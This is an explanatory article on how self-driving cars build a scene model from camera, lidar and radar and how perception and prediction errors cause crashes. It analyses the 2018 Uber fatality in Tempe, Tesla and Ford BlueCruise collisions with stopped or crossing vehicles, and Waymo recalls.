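# How self-driving cars misperceive the road and mispredict other road users

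## How does a self-driving car build its picture of the road?

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to do some or all of a human driver's work. The sensors measure the surroundings many times a second. The software uses these measurements to build a scene model, which is an estimate of what objects and road conditions surround the car and what other road users will do next. It then chooses a path and speed based only on this model, so if the model omits a pedestrian, the car drives as if the pedestrian were not there.

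Self-driving technology is in everyday use. Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its driverless taxis have covered more than 200 million miles. Tesla sells software that does most of the driving while the customer supervises.

An example with one cyclist shows how the process works. Suppose the cyclist is riding on the right side of a city street at 5 metres per second, and a self-driving car is 60 metres behind, travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, or about 14 metres per second. The gap closes at about 9 metres per second, so at these speeds the car would reach the cyclist in a little under seven seconds.

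### What the sensors measure

Waymo (2024) announced a sensor set for its current generation of vehicles with 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radars, whose overlapping views reach up to 500 metres. The cyclist, 60 metres away, should be well within range of all three kinds of sensor, each of which measures something different about her.

A camera records colour and fine detail, so it is the best sensor for telling a cyclist from a pedestrian and the only one of the three that can tell a red light from a green one. But a single lens cannot measure distance. Software has to infer it from visual patterns learned in training, as Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues explain in *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of the field. Darkness and direct sunlight also spoil the image.

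Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return. A pulse that bounces off the cyclist comes back after about 400 nanoseconds, and half that time multiplied by the speed of light gives a distance of 60 metres. Many such returns make up a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture that needs no daylight. *AD²* (2026), a paper on attacks against driving software, lists poor detection of dark and mirror-like objects among lidar's drawbacks, along with gaps between the layers of measurements. If the layers lie 0.2 degrees apart, they are about 21 centimetres apart at 60 metres, so only about eight of them cross a rider 1.7 metres tall, and only four do at 120 metres.

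Radar uses radio waves to measure an object's distance and, from the change in frequency of the returning wave, how fast it is approaching or receding. Fog and rain barely affect it. Its picture is coarse, however, and depends heavily on what objects are made of. Metal reflects the signal strongly, while wood lets nearly all of it through. *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that pedestrians reflect radar weakly, that radar is less sensitive to stationary objects, and that metal objects tend to produce false detections. The cyclist would probably show up as a handful of returns, many of them from the bicycle, which would give a good measure of speed but only a poor outline.

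Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues rate the three sensors as follows.

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of distance | Moderate | Very high | High |
| Measurement of speed | None | Limited | Very high |
| Telling kinds of object apart | Very high | Moderate | Low |
| Operation at night | Poor | Very good | Very good |
| Operation in heavy rain, fog, snow or dust | Poor | Poor | Very good |

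The survey's text contradicts one of these ratings by describing lidar as reliable in heavy rain, snow and fog. The table is more likely to be right, because *AD²* also lists weather among lidar's weaknesses. Individual products can do better than the table suggests. Waymo (2026) says its newest lidar is better at penetrating bad weather and road spray.

Many systems add a stored map that shows lanes, signs and other fixed features in detail. The car matches its sensor readings against the map to work out its exact position. The map also reduces the work of perception, the software that uses sensor data to detect, classify and locate objects. Waymo calls its map a "prior", information the system has before any sensor reading arrives. In the cyclist's case, the map might show that the bicycle lane ends 20 metres ahead of her, even if snow covers the paint. Streets change, and an old map can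 put a lane that no longer exists into the scene model. Waymo says it updates its maps continuously and treats them as an input alongside the sensors.

### From measurement to decision

Perception starts with detection, in which the software picks out a patch of the camera image and a cluster of lidar points as one object. It then classifies the object, giving it a label such as "cyclist" and usually a confidence score. At some point in this process, the software also combines data from the different sensors, which engineers call sensor fusion. Waymo, for example, attaches lidar distances to camera images. Fusion can also resolve contradictions between sensors. Waymo (2021) gives the example of a camera detecting a stop sign that lidar helps identify as a reflection in a shop window or a picture on the back of a bus.

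Perception then outputs something like "cyclist, 60 metres ahead, 2 metres to the right". Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, points out that a detector typically passes on only a box and a class label, and drops context that could have helped later. For example, the box and label would not show that the cyclist had just glanced over her shoulder, which would warn a human driver that she is about to pull out.

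Tracking links detections over time, so that each object keeps one identity, position history and speed. If the lidar scans ten times a second, the cyclist, riding at 5 metres per second, moves half a metre between scans. An error of 10 centimetres in each of two positions can then throw the calculated speed off by 2 metres per second. A tracker can steady the estimate by averaging over several scans, which takes a few tenths of a second. It then passes on the cyclist's identity, speed and position history, which shows a slight drift to the left.

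The prediction stage forecasts where each tracked road user will go in the next few seconds. For the cyclist, it might give an 80 per cent chance that she rides straight on and a 20 per cent chance that she swings left around a parked van. The planner uses these forecasts to choose the car's path and speed. Here it might slow the car a little and move it over to leave her room. A final control stage turns the plan into steering and braking. The whole cycle repeats quickly. Tesla's software runs it 36 times a second, according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026). At that rate, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels less than 40 centimetres per cycle.

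Each stage in such a chain works from the output of the stage before, so an early error can pass through to the later stages. If perception labels the cyclist as a pedestrian, prediction may forecast a walking pace, and the planner will then make a plan that suits a pedestrian rather than a cyclist.

### The ways a scene model can be false

*Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, reproduces a list of 16 ways driving software goes wrong, including missed, ghost, misplaced and misclassified objects and wrong trajectories. Late recognition and misreadings of a whole scene belong with these errors, because a car can eventually perceive every object correctly and still crash. The examples here are invented.

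- Missed detection, in which a real object is absent from the scene model: a cyclist in black rides past a black van, and the scene model contains only the van.
- Phantom detection, in which the scene model contains an object that does not exist: a cloud of steam from a manhole enters it as a solid obstacle.
- Wrong class: the software labels a cyclist waiting at the kerb as a signpost, so prediction expects her to stay put.
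- Wrong position or speed: the scene model places the cyclist one metre to the right of where she is riding.
- Late recognition: the software first detects the cyclist at 15 metres, when a car at 50 kilometres per hour can barely stop.
- Wrong forecast: prediction has the cyclist riding straight on, and she turns left across the car's path.
- Wrong reading of the whole scene: every cone and worker is in the right place in the scene model, and the car drives into the lane that they close off.

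These categories overlap. In late recognition, the car misses something at first but detects it before the crash, and a wrong class often causes a wrong forecast. Occlusion, when one object blocks the sensors' view of another, complicates the categories further. No sensor on the car can detect a child completely hidden behind a truck, so the software can only allow for the chance that somebody is there.

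Misreadings of a whole scene are the hardest errors to identify. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a vehicle on fire on the road ahead, with open lanes beside it. A sensible driver would turn around, even though a complete and accurate list of objects would show a clear way through.

### Who is there to catch the error

Everything so far applies to both driver assistance and automated driving systems. Driver assistance steers and brakes, but a human must supervise and take over when needed. An automated driving system is hardware and software that does all of the driving within set conditions, without needing a human to watch. The engineering society SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Driver assistance goes up to Level 2, and automated driving systems cover Levels 3 to 5.

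A system's name and appearance are a poor guide to whether it is driver assistance or a driverless system. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can carry out a whole trip, yet it is driver assistance. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who are mostly enthusiastic about the product, say the driver must watch the road and be ready to take control instantly, so they treat the driver's attention as part of the safety case. If the software misses a cyclist, the driver is supposed to brake. A driverless taxi has nobody ready to brake, so the system has to catch its own mistakes.

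The conditions a car is designed to drive in matter as much as its level of automation. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain, and they can include particular streets, kinds of road and weather. Waymo opened in Austin within a fixed area and enlarged it as data came in. Staying within the limits depends partly on perception. The list in Khan and colleagues' study includes misclassifying the weather, the road and the traffic, and any of these errors could leave a car driving in conditions its makers had ruled out.

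### When nothing is broken

If a cracked camera lens hides a cyclist from a self-driving car, that is a fault, and repairing the lens fixes it. But the software can also miss a cyclist when nothing is broken, for example because she is riding a low recumbent bicycle that hardly ever appeared in the training data. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a hazard that arises because the system as designed cannot handle the situation. The gap between the training data and the street is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. The industry standard ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

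Functional insufficiencies seem to be much more common than faults. Khan and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of more than 2,500 reports from California, where companies must report whenever a test car leaves autonomous mode. The analysis attributed 69 per cent of these events to insufficiencies and 14 per cent to faults. The exact split is somewhat uncertain because the companies write their own descriptions, many of which are vague.

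Either problem can lead to a software recall, which is a formal safety-defect filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator. The usual remedy is a software update, which the manufacturer can often send to the cars wirelessly. The filings are valuable evidence about perception errors because the manufacturer has to describe the defect and what it is doing about it.

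### Separate stages or one network

Engineers call this chain from detection to planning a modular design. Its main advantage is that people can inspect what passes between the stages. If the car hits the cyclist, an engineer can check whether the perception stage failed to detect her or the prediction stage misjudged her movement. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) acknowledges this advantage but identifies a drawback, which is that errors propagate from one stage to the next.

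The alternative is a single neural network that turns sensor data into a path or steering commands. Kapse traces the idea to ALVINN, a 1989 system that steered using a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a laser range finder. Modern versions typically learn first by imitating human drivers and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards safe and smooth driving and takes place partly in simulation. Developers train the network end to end, so a bad driving decision leads to corrections in every layer, including those that process the raw input. Training therefore determines which details of the scene the network keeps, and the cyclist's glance might be one of them. However, the network's decisions are hard to explain.

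In practice the two designs have become more alike. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who notes that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, and that a network with distinct modules can be trained that way too. Waymo's own system combines both designs. One component merges the sensor data and outputs explicit objects, another uses a model with language training to interpret unusual scenes, and a third predicts what other road users will do and proposes the car's path. During training, corrections flow back through the whole system.

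Other leading developers keep less of the old structure, or keep it in a separate system. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) groups Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as builders of end-to-end networks. Tesla made the change in 2024 and uses only cameras, but end-to-end models can use other sensors too. Rivian trains its driving model end to end on cameras, radar and a forward-facing laser sensor. NVIDIA runs an end-to-end system alongside a classical one that acts as a safety guardrail, and supplies both to Mercedes-Benz for driver assistance. Mercedes has also agreed to put Wayve's software into production cars within two years, as Lambert reports in *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (2026).

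Waymo told Axios that pure end-to-end systems cannot meet its safety bar. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry would also protect its head start, and rapid progress in AI could still prove the company wrong. To address the safety risk, Waymo uses a separate layer of onboard software that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. This check can reject a path that runs through a cyclist in the scene model, but if the cyclist is missing from the model, it will approve the path unless it has another source of information about her.

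## Why did a car that detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds ahead still hit her?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture* (Laing, 2020) describes it as probably the first time a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own experimental automated driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

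*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024), which uses this crash as a motivating example, lists four possible causes: a missed detection, a movement that the software ignored, an over-aggressive plan and a faulty control command. The car's data rule out a missed detection, because Herzberg was in the scene model for 5.6 seconds. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and for most of that time it forecast that she would stay out of the car's way.

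### What the car recorded

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed those seconds from data that Uber supplied. The account below comes from its *Vehicle Automation Report* and its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h). Herzberg was walking from left to right, away from any crosswalk, and had to cross two left-turn lanes and another through lane to reach the car's lane.

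| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 99 m | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
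| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane: danger recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 4 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane: alert sounds, gradual slowing planned |

The NTSB gives the distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds. The others are estimates from the logged speeds. "Other" was Uber's label for an unknown object.

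The system reported no sensor or software faults during the trip, so this was a functional insufficiency. The NTSB does not explain why the class kept changing. Distance may be part of the reason. In *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality* (2019), the self-driving car commentator Brad Templeton points out that a person walking a bicycle is only a blurry cluster of lidar points until the car gets close. The cameras could have helped, but every class in the log came from lidar or radar. Templeton notes that the investigators published almost nothing about what the camera software detected. In the video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact.

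### How the software lost her movement

Herzberg walked roughly nine metres across the road in those 5.6 seconds, always in the same direction. A short series of her past positions would have shown this, however the software classified her. Uber's system kept such a history, but whenever the perception software changed an object's class, the prediction software stopped using that history and treated the object as if it had just appeared.

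The table shows this effect 4.2 seconds before impact, when the class changes from "other" to "vehicle" and the forecast is "stationary", because an object with no past positions has no measurable movement. By 3.9 seconds the system has recorded a little movement, and the forecast changes to a vehicle travelling along the next lane. The class then changes several more times, and each change erases any accumulated evidence that she was crossing. The radar's early estimate of her speed did not help either, because the system treated her as a new object when lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later.

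Templeton calls discarding the tracking history the real technical error. He argues that wrong classes are common in driving software and that tracking is supposed to limit the harm they do. That seems right, but judging by the log, keeping the history might not have been enough. The class stayed at "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough for Herzberg to walk about a metre and a half sideways and reach the edge of the car's lane. The system still predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

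### What each class assumed

That forecast came from the other half of Uber's prediction method. Besides using the position history, the software gave each object a goal, or assumed intention, based on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classed as "other" got no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

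None of these assumptions fit a woman walking across the road. When the system classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, it predicted that she would travel in the same direction as the car, one lane over. When it classified her as an unknown object, it predicted that she would stay where she was. Neither prediction required the car to slow down. At 1.5 seconds before impact, when she was already partly in the car's lane, the system predicted that she would stay still, so it planned a path around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. That path was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later.

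Uber's software also gave no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still use the person's measured speed to predict a crossing, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The missing goal became the best-known explanation of the crash. Fortune (2019), for example, reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. Templeton had written much the same, but withdrew the claim after the NTSB's hearing. He argues that the missing goal played no part because the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

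The log supports him on this narrow point, but NTSB still lists the missing goal among the reasons for the wrong forecast. It would have mattered if the software had recognised her even occasionally. Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers, since its operators told investigators they met them during tests and its training course included them.

### Why the brakes waited

The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then followed a rule that Uber called action suppression. The rule applied in emergencies, which Uber defined as cases where avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. The system held back its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake violently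 for a hazard that did not exist.

After that second, the system would brake as hard as the limits allowed if that could still prevent the crash. If not, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. It would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

This combination was seriously flawed because an emergency, by definition, already needed more braking than the limits allowed. One second later, the car would be closer and would need to brake even harder, unless the obstacle had moved or a way around it had opened up. So if a real person stayed in its path, the car would almost inevitably only sound an alert and slow gently. The rule also relied on the operator to step in, but the system did not alert her when the second began. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before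 the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### Why 1.2 seconds was too late

A car travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At 44 mph (19.7 m/s), a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in 19.7² ÷ 14, or about 28 metres.

Uber's limit on jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, lengthens the stopping distance. At 5 m/s³, the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car covers about 25 metres in that time. It then needs another 16 metres to stop, for a total of 41. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car had 107 metres, more than two and a half times what it needed even under Uber's cautious braking limits.

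The car could have stopped within those limits until a little over two seconds before impact. At that moment, its scene model represented her as a cyclist riding along the next lane.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from her and travelling at 43 mph. It would have needed 27 metres to stop, even if it had instantly braked at 7 m/s². With the jerk limit, the brakes would barely have reached full strength before the car got to her, and it would have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph. Removing the one-second wait alone would therefore not have prevented the collision.

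The Volvo could brake harder than Uber's software allowed. Tempe police found that it could slow at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s², on that stretch of road. At that rate it would have stopped in about 21 metres, just short of her, if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Templeton did a similar calculation after NTSB's preliminary report, in *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality* (2018), and concluded that the car would have barely touched her or stopped with inches to spare. Because brakes take a moment to build up force, a low-speed impact would have been more likely than a clean stop.

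The car only had to slow down, because Herzberg was walking out of its path. Braking at 2 m/s² from 3.9 seconds before impact would have delayed the car by more than a second, long enough for her to walk nearly two metres further. With a correct forecast a few seconds ahead, the car could have avoided her by braking so gently that passengers would hardly have noticed.

Volvo's standard collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, might also have prevented the crash. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the braking system had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. At its hearing and in its final report, the NTSB cited Volvo simulations that varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The emergency braking came on 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car avoided her in 17 of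 20 simulations, usually because she had time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its model assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

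### What Uber changed

Uber rewrote the parts of the software that had failed. The prediction software now kept an object's past positions when its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. Uber phased out action suppression, allowed hard braking even when it could only make a crash less severe, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. It also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

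The braking changes alone would probably not have prevented the crash. If the new software had recognised the danger at the same 1.2 seconds, with braking still limited to 7 m/s², the car would have reached Herzberg at roughly 23 mph instead of 39 mph. She would have had a far better chance of surviving, but the car needed an earlier and better forecast to avoid her.

Uber tested the new software by running a September 2018 version on the sensor data from the crash. In this simulation, the software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and started braking more than four seconds ahead, which prevented the collision. This result is plausible because 88 metres is about twice the distance the car needed to stop, even under the old jerk limit.

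The result is still weak evidence that the problem was solved. Uber ran the simulation itself, on a scene its engineers had good reason to study closely. The new version also included other, unspecified changes, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from keeping the history and how much from classifying her correctly. A harder test would have been to make the system keep changing her classification and see whether its forecast stayed accurate. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it dropped action suppression, but its cars were then driving at no more than 25 mph.

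### The official cause and the design

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause, rather than the software, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. According to the streaming provider's records, her account was playing a television show for the whole drive. She looked down towards the phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. The agency estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding. That estimate looks cautious, because two seconds before impact the car was still nearly 40 metres from the point of impact, and its brakes could stop it in little more than half that distance.

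The contributing factors the NTSB listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. They also included Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The state set up a committee on self-driving vehicles in 2015, but it met only twice, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash*.

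Templeton defends the focus on the operator. He argues that every experimental car has flaws that would cause a crash if its safety driver were watching a video, so blaming those flaws amounts to blaming road testing itself. Visual Expert, a human factors site, criticises the NTSB for leaving the driving system out of its contributing factors. It points out that the system failed to identify Herzberg for more than four seconds, then waited another second before asking the operator to take over.

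The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the NTSB does criticise the design in its detailed findings. It faults Uber for not managing the software's known inability to handle such a crossing, for ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable, and for switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing them. But the agency declined to treat an immature system's mistakes as the cause of a crash that a human was there to prevent.

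That is a fair way to judge a test programme if the human backup is good, but Uber's own decisions had made its backup poor. About five months before the crash, the company cut the crew from two people to one, although Templeton notes that it had 254 operators in Tempe for 40 cars. It had cameras pointing at the operators but rarely checked the footage, even after catching 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. This operator had driven the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and such uneventful repetition makes people stop watching. Robert Sumwalt, NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019). The operator could have prevented the crash, but the wrong forecast came from the software, and a driverless car running the same software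 would have had nobody to correct it.

No court decided how much blame the design deserved, although Marquette Law School's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All* (2020) argues that the errors were simple enough for ordinary judges and juries to understand. According to *What's my role?* (Ryan and colleagues, 2024), prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

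Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It resumed testing that December with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters. In August 2020 Uber promised to publish more safety information, but it gave up on self-driving before the end of that year, as Wired reported.

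## Why do cars fail to detect objects in plain view?

Uber's software had Herzberg in its scene model for more than five seconds but predicted her movement wrongly. In other crashes, a fire truck, a trailer or a stopped car was in the sensors' line of sight, but the software detected it only in the last half-second or not at all. Some of these were true detection failures. In others, the sensors may well have picked up the object, but engineers had designed the software to ignore such readings because most are false alarms.

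### Stopped vehicles

Radar detects moving vehicles far more easily than stopped ones, because it distinguishes objects largely by how fast they approach. If a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, a stopped vehicle ahead approaches at that speed, and so does every road sign, bridge and guard rail. A lorry driving ahead at 25 metres per second approaches at only 5, which separates it from the background. Ordinary car radar also measures direction and height coarsely, so it cannot easily distinguish a distant stationary object in the lane from one beside or above it. Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Carrier Management that a car that braked for every object its radar sensed ahead would produce endless false alarms.

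To take invented numbers, suppose a car passes 200 signs, bridges and gantries an hour and meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once every 500 hours. It would pass 100,000 harmless objects for every stopped vehicle. If the radar software mistook one in 1,000 of those objects for a stopped vehicle, the car would brake unnecessarily 100 times for each real emergency.

One way to reduce false alarms is to brake only when radar and camera agree. If the camera software independently makes the same mistake one time in 100, false alarms fall to about one per real emergency. But the car will also miss more stopped vehicles. If each sensor independently detects 90 per cent of them, the two will agree on only 81 per cent. If darkness cuts the camera's detection rate to 30 per cent, that figure falls to 27 per cent.

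A Tesla Model S with such a rule hit a fire truck in Culver City, California, on 22 January 2018. The car was following another vehicle at 21 mph (34 km/h) on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, and the fire truck stood diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights flashing. According to the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, the vehicle in front moved into the next lane three to four seconds before the impact, which engineers call a cut-out. The Tesla then had no vehicle to follow, so its cruise control accelerated towards its set speed of 80 mph. The system detected a stationary object and sounded a warning 0.49 seconds before impact. The car hit the truck at 31 mph, and nobody was hurt.

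Three seconds before impact, the car was roughly 35 metres from the truck and travelling at 21 mph, so it could have stopped in less than 7 metres by braking at 7 m/s². By the time it detected the truck, it had accelerated and needed about 13 metres to stop, but it had less than 7. If it had held its speed and detected the truck at the same distance, hard braking would have come close to preventing the crash.

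Tesla told the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent the system from classifying a vehicle as a threat, and a fire truck parked at an angle is an unusual shape. Investigators did not have the camera's data, so they could not tell from the log which sensor caused the delay. Carrier Management reports that several cars, including the Mercedes C-Class, BMW 5 Series and Nissan Leaf, also struggled with stationary objects and cut-outs when the safety-rating body Euro NCAP tested them in 2018.

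### The same weakness at motorway speed

Six years later, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stopped cars at more than 70 mph and killed three people. Both Mustangs were running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance, which uses a camera and radar, and neither braked. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers the drivers' conduct at length, but also explains why the technology did so little.

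Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a stationary vehicle, which Ford defines as one that the sensors have never registered as moving, such as a car that had already stopped when they first detected it. The system still responds to a car that brakes to a halt in front of the Ford. Ford chose this rule because signs, overpasses and bridge supports can register as stopped vehicles at long range, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual did not mention the rule. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the threshold as 62 mph, but both cars were traveling well above either speed.

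That left automatic emergency braking, which has no such speed limit for vehicles but requires high confidence from radar and camera together. Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this kind to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at high speed at night.

The log from the second crash, in Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, fits that account. Two seconds before impact, the Ford was about 64 metres from a stopped Hyundai, and braking at 1 g would have stopped it in about 59 metres. But at that moment the system had registered a moving vehicle ahead and almost five metres to the right, probably a car that had just swerved round the Hyundai. It registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, at 15 metres, when braking could have reduced the Ford's speed by just a few miles per hour. The camera software never reported a threat, so the NTSB thinks this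 late detection probably came from radar alone. The recorder stores only the vehicle that the system is treating as the one to follow, so the system's wider model of the scene may have included the Hyundai earlier.

In the first crash, in San Antonio on 24 February 2024, a Ford hit a stopped Honda that had been in clear view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds, under street lighting. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The car that had swerved round the Honda was at least five seconds ahead of the Ford, so the crash cannot be explained as a cut-out, in which the car ahead moves aside and suddenly reveals an obstacle. The module that should have recorded the sensor data saved nothing, so nobody can say whether the Ford failed to detect the Honda or detected it and did not respond. The NTSB listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle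 as a contributing factor.

NHTSA's investigation suggests that these were extreme cases of a common problem. The agency gathered 32 crash reports and 2,004 non-crash reports about the Mach-E and similar Ford models. Not all of them concern stopped vehicles, but NHTSA identified a trend of complaints that cruise control had failed to respond to a stopped or slow vehicle, and that the driver had to brake hard or emergency braking activated. The agency upgraded the investigation in January 2025 and was still requesting data from Ford that June in its *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025).

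The Mach-E had done well in the safety tests of its day. The NTSB's figures show why that was little comfort.

| Test or crash | Top speed towards a stopped vehicle |
|---|---|
| US government ratings when Ford built the cars | 25 mph for braking, 45 mph for warnings |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), same period | 25 mph |
| Euro NCAP, same period | 50 mph |
| IIHS since April 2025 | 43 mph |
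| US rule for new cars from September 2029 | 62 mph without a collision; must at least brake up to 90 mph |
| Philadelphia crash | 72 mph |
| San Antonio crash | 75 mph |

Euro NCAP has since added cut-outs to its cruise control tests, at up to 56 mph, but the vehicle revealed is moving. The US rule is the larger change because it applies in the dark, with dipped headlights, as well as by day. It also requires cars to avoid pedestrians at up to 45 mph. Above 62 mph it sets no minimum reduction in impact speed, but even partial slowing could greatly reduce the risk of serious injury. The NTSB calculates that if a car at 74 mph braked at the point where a car at 62 mph would have to brake to avoid a crash, it would hit at about 39 mph. According to crash research the NTSB cites, the chance of serious or fatal injury is about 76 per cent in an impact at 74 mph and below 1 per cent at 39 mph.

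### A vehicle seen from the side

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. The NTSB records a clear, dry day with the sun high and behind the car, and a witness reported no obstruction or glare.

A detector learns what a vehicle looks like from labelled examples. If most of them show vehicles from behind, the detector comes to rely on features such as a pair of tail lights, a number plate and wheels at the bottom corners. The side of a trailer is a long blank panel with a gap beneath it, which at Williston was high enough for the Tesla's bonnet to pass under. Radar also has difficulty, because a truck crossing at right angles has almost no speed along the car's line of sight and so approaches at the same rate as an overhead sign.

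Popular Science's *Tesla’s fatal crash can’t be blamed on software errors* reports that, according to NHTSA's investigation, the car's braking system was designed to prevent rear-end collisions and was not expected to handle crossing traffic. This explanation is simpler than Tesla's suggestion after the crash that the car had failed to distinguish a white trailer from the sky. The NTSB's findings, reproduced by ISHN, also state that the system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck". Los Angeles Times' *U.S. safety board opens investigation into second Tesla Autopilot crash* (2018) reports that the NTSB found that no carmaker's technology in the 2016 model year was designed to brake for crossing vehicles.

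The design explanation is stronger because it would apply to a trailer of any colour, though poor contrast may have made detection even harder. The problem also continued in later cars. In 2019 a Tesla Model 3 struck the side of another crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, and the NTSB investigated that crash too.

More varied training data can narrow this gap. Lidar can also reveal objects that the software cannot classify, because a dense cluster of points at windscreen height means something solid is there. Regulation has done less to address the problem. The 2029 US rule requires tests with pedestrians and with vehicles ahead that are stopped, moving more slowly or braking, so a manufacturer could meet it with a system that does not respond to a crossing trailer.

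### Poles, chains and gates

Waymo's driverless cars carry lidar, yet they have hit objects that a person would consider obvious. In May 2024 one struck a wooden utility pole in Phoenix, and Waymo recalled more than 670 cars. A year later it recalled the software on 1,212 cars because of collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. The filing lists 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none with injuries, according to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. NBC Washington reports "at least seven", but the higher figure is probably better because KTVU attributes it directly to the filing.

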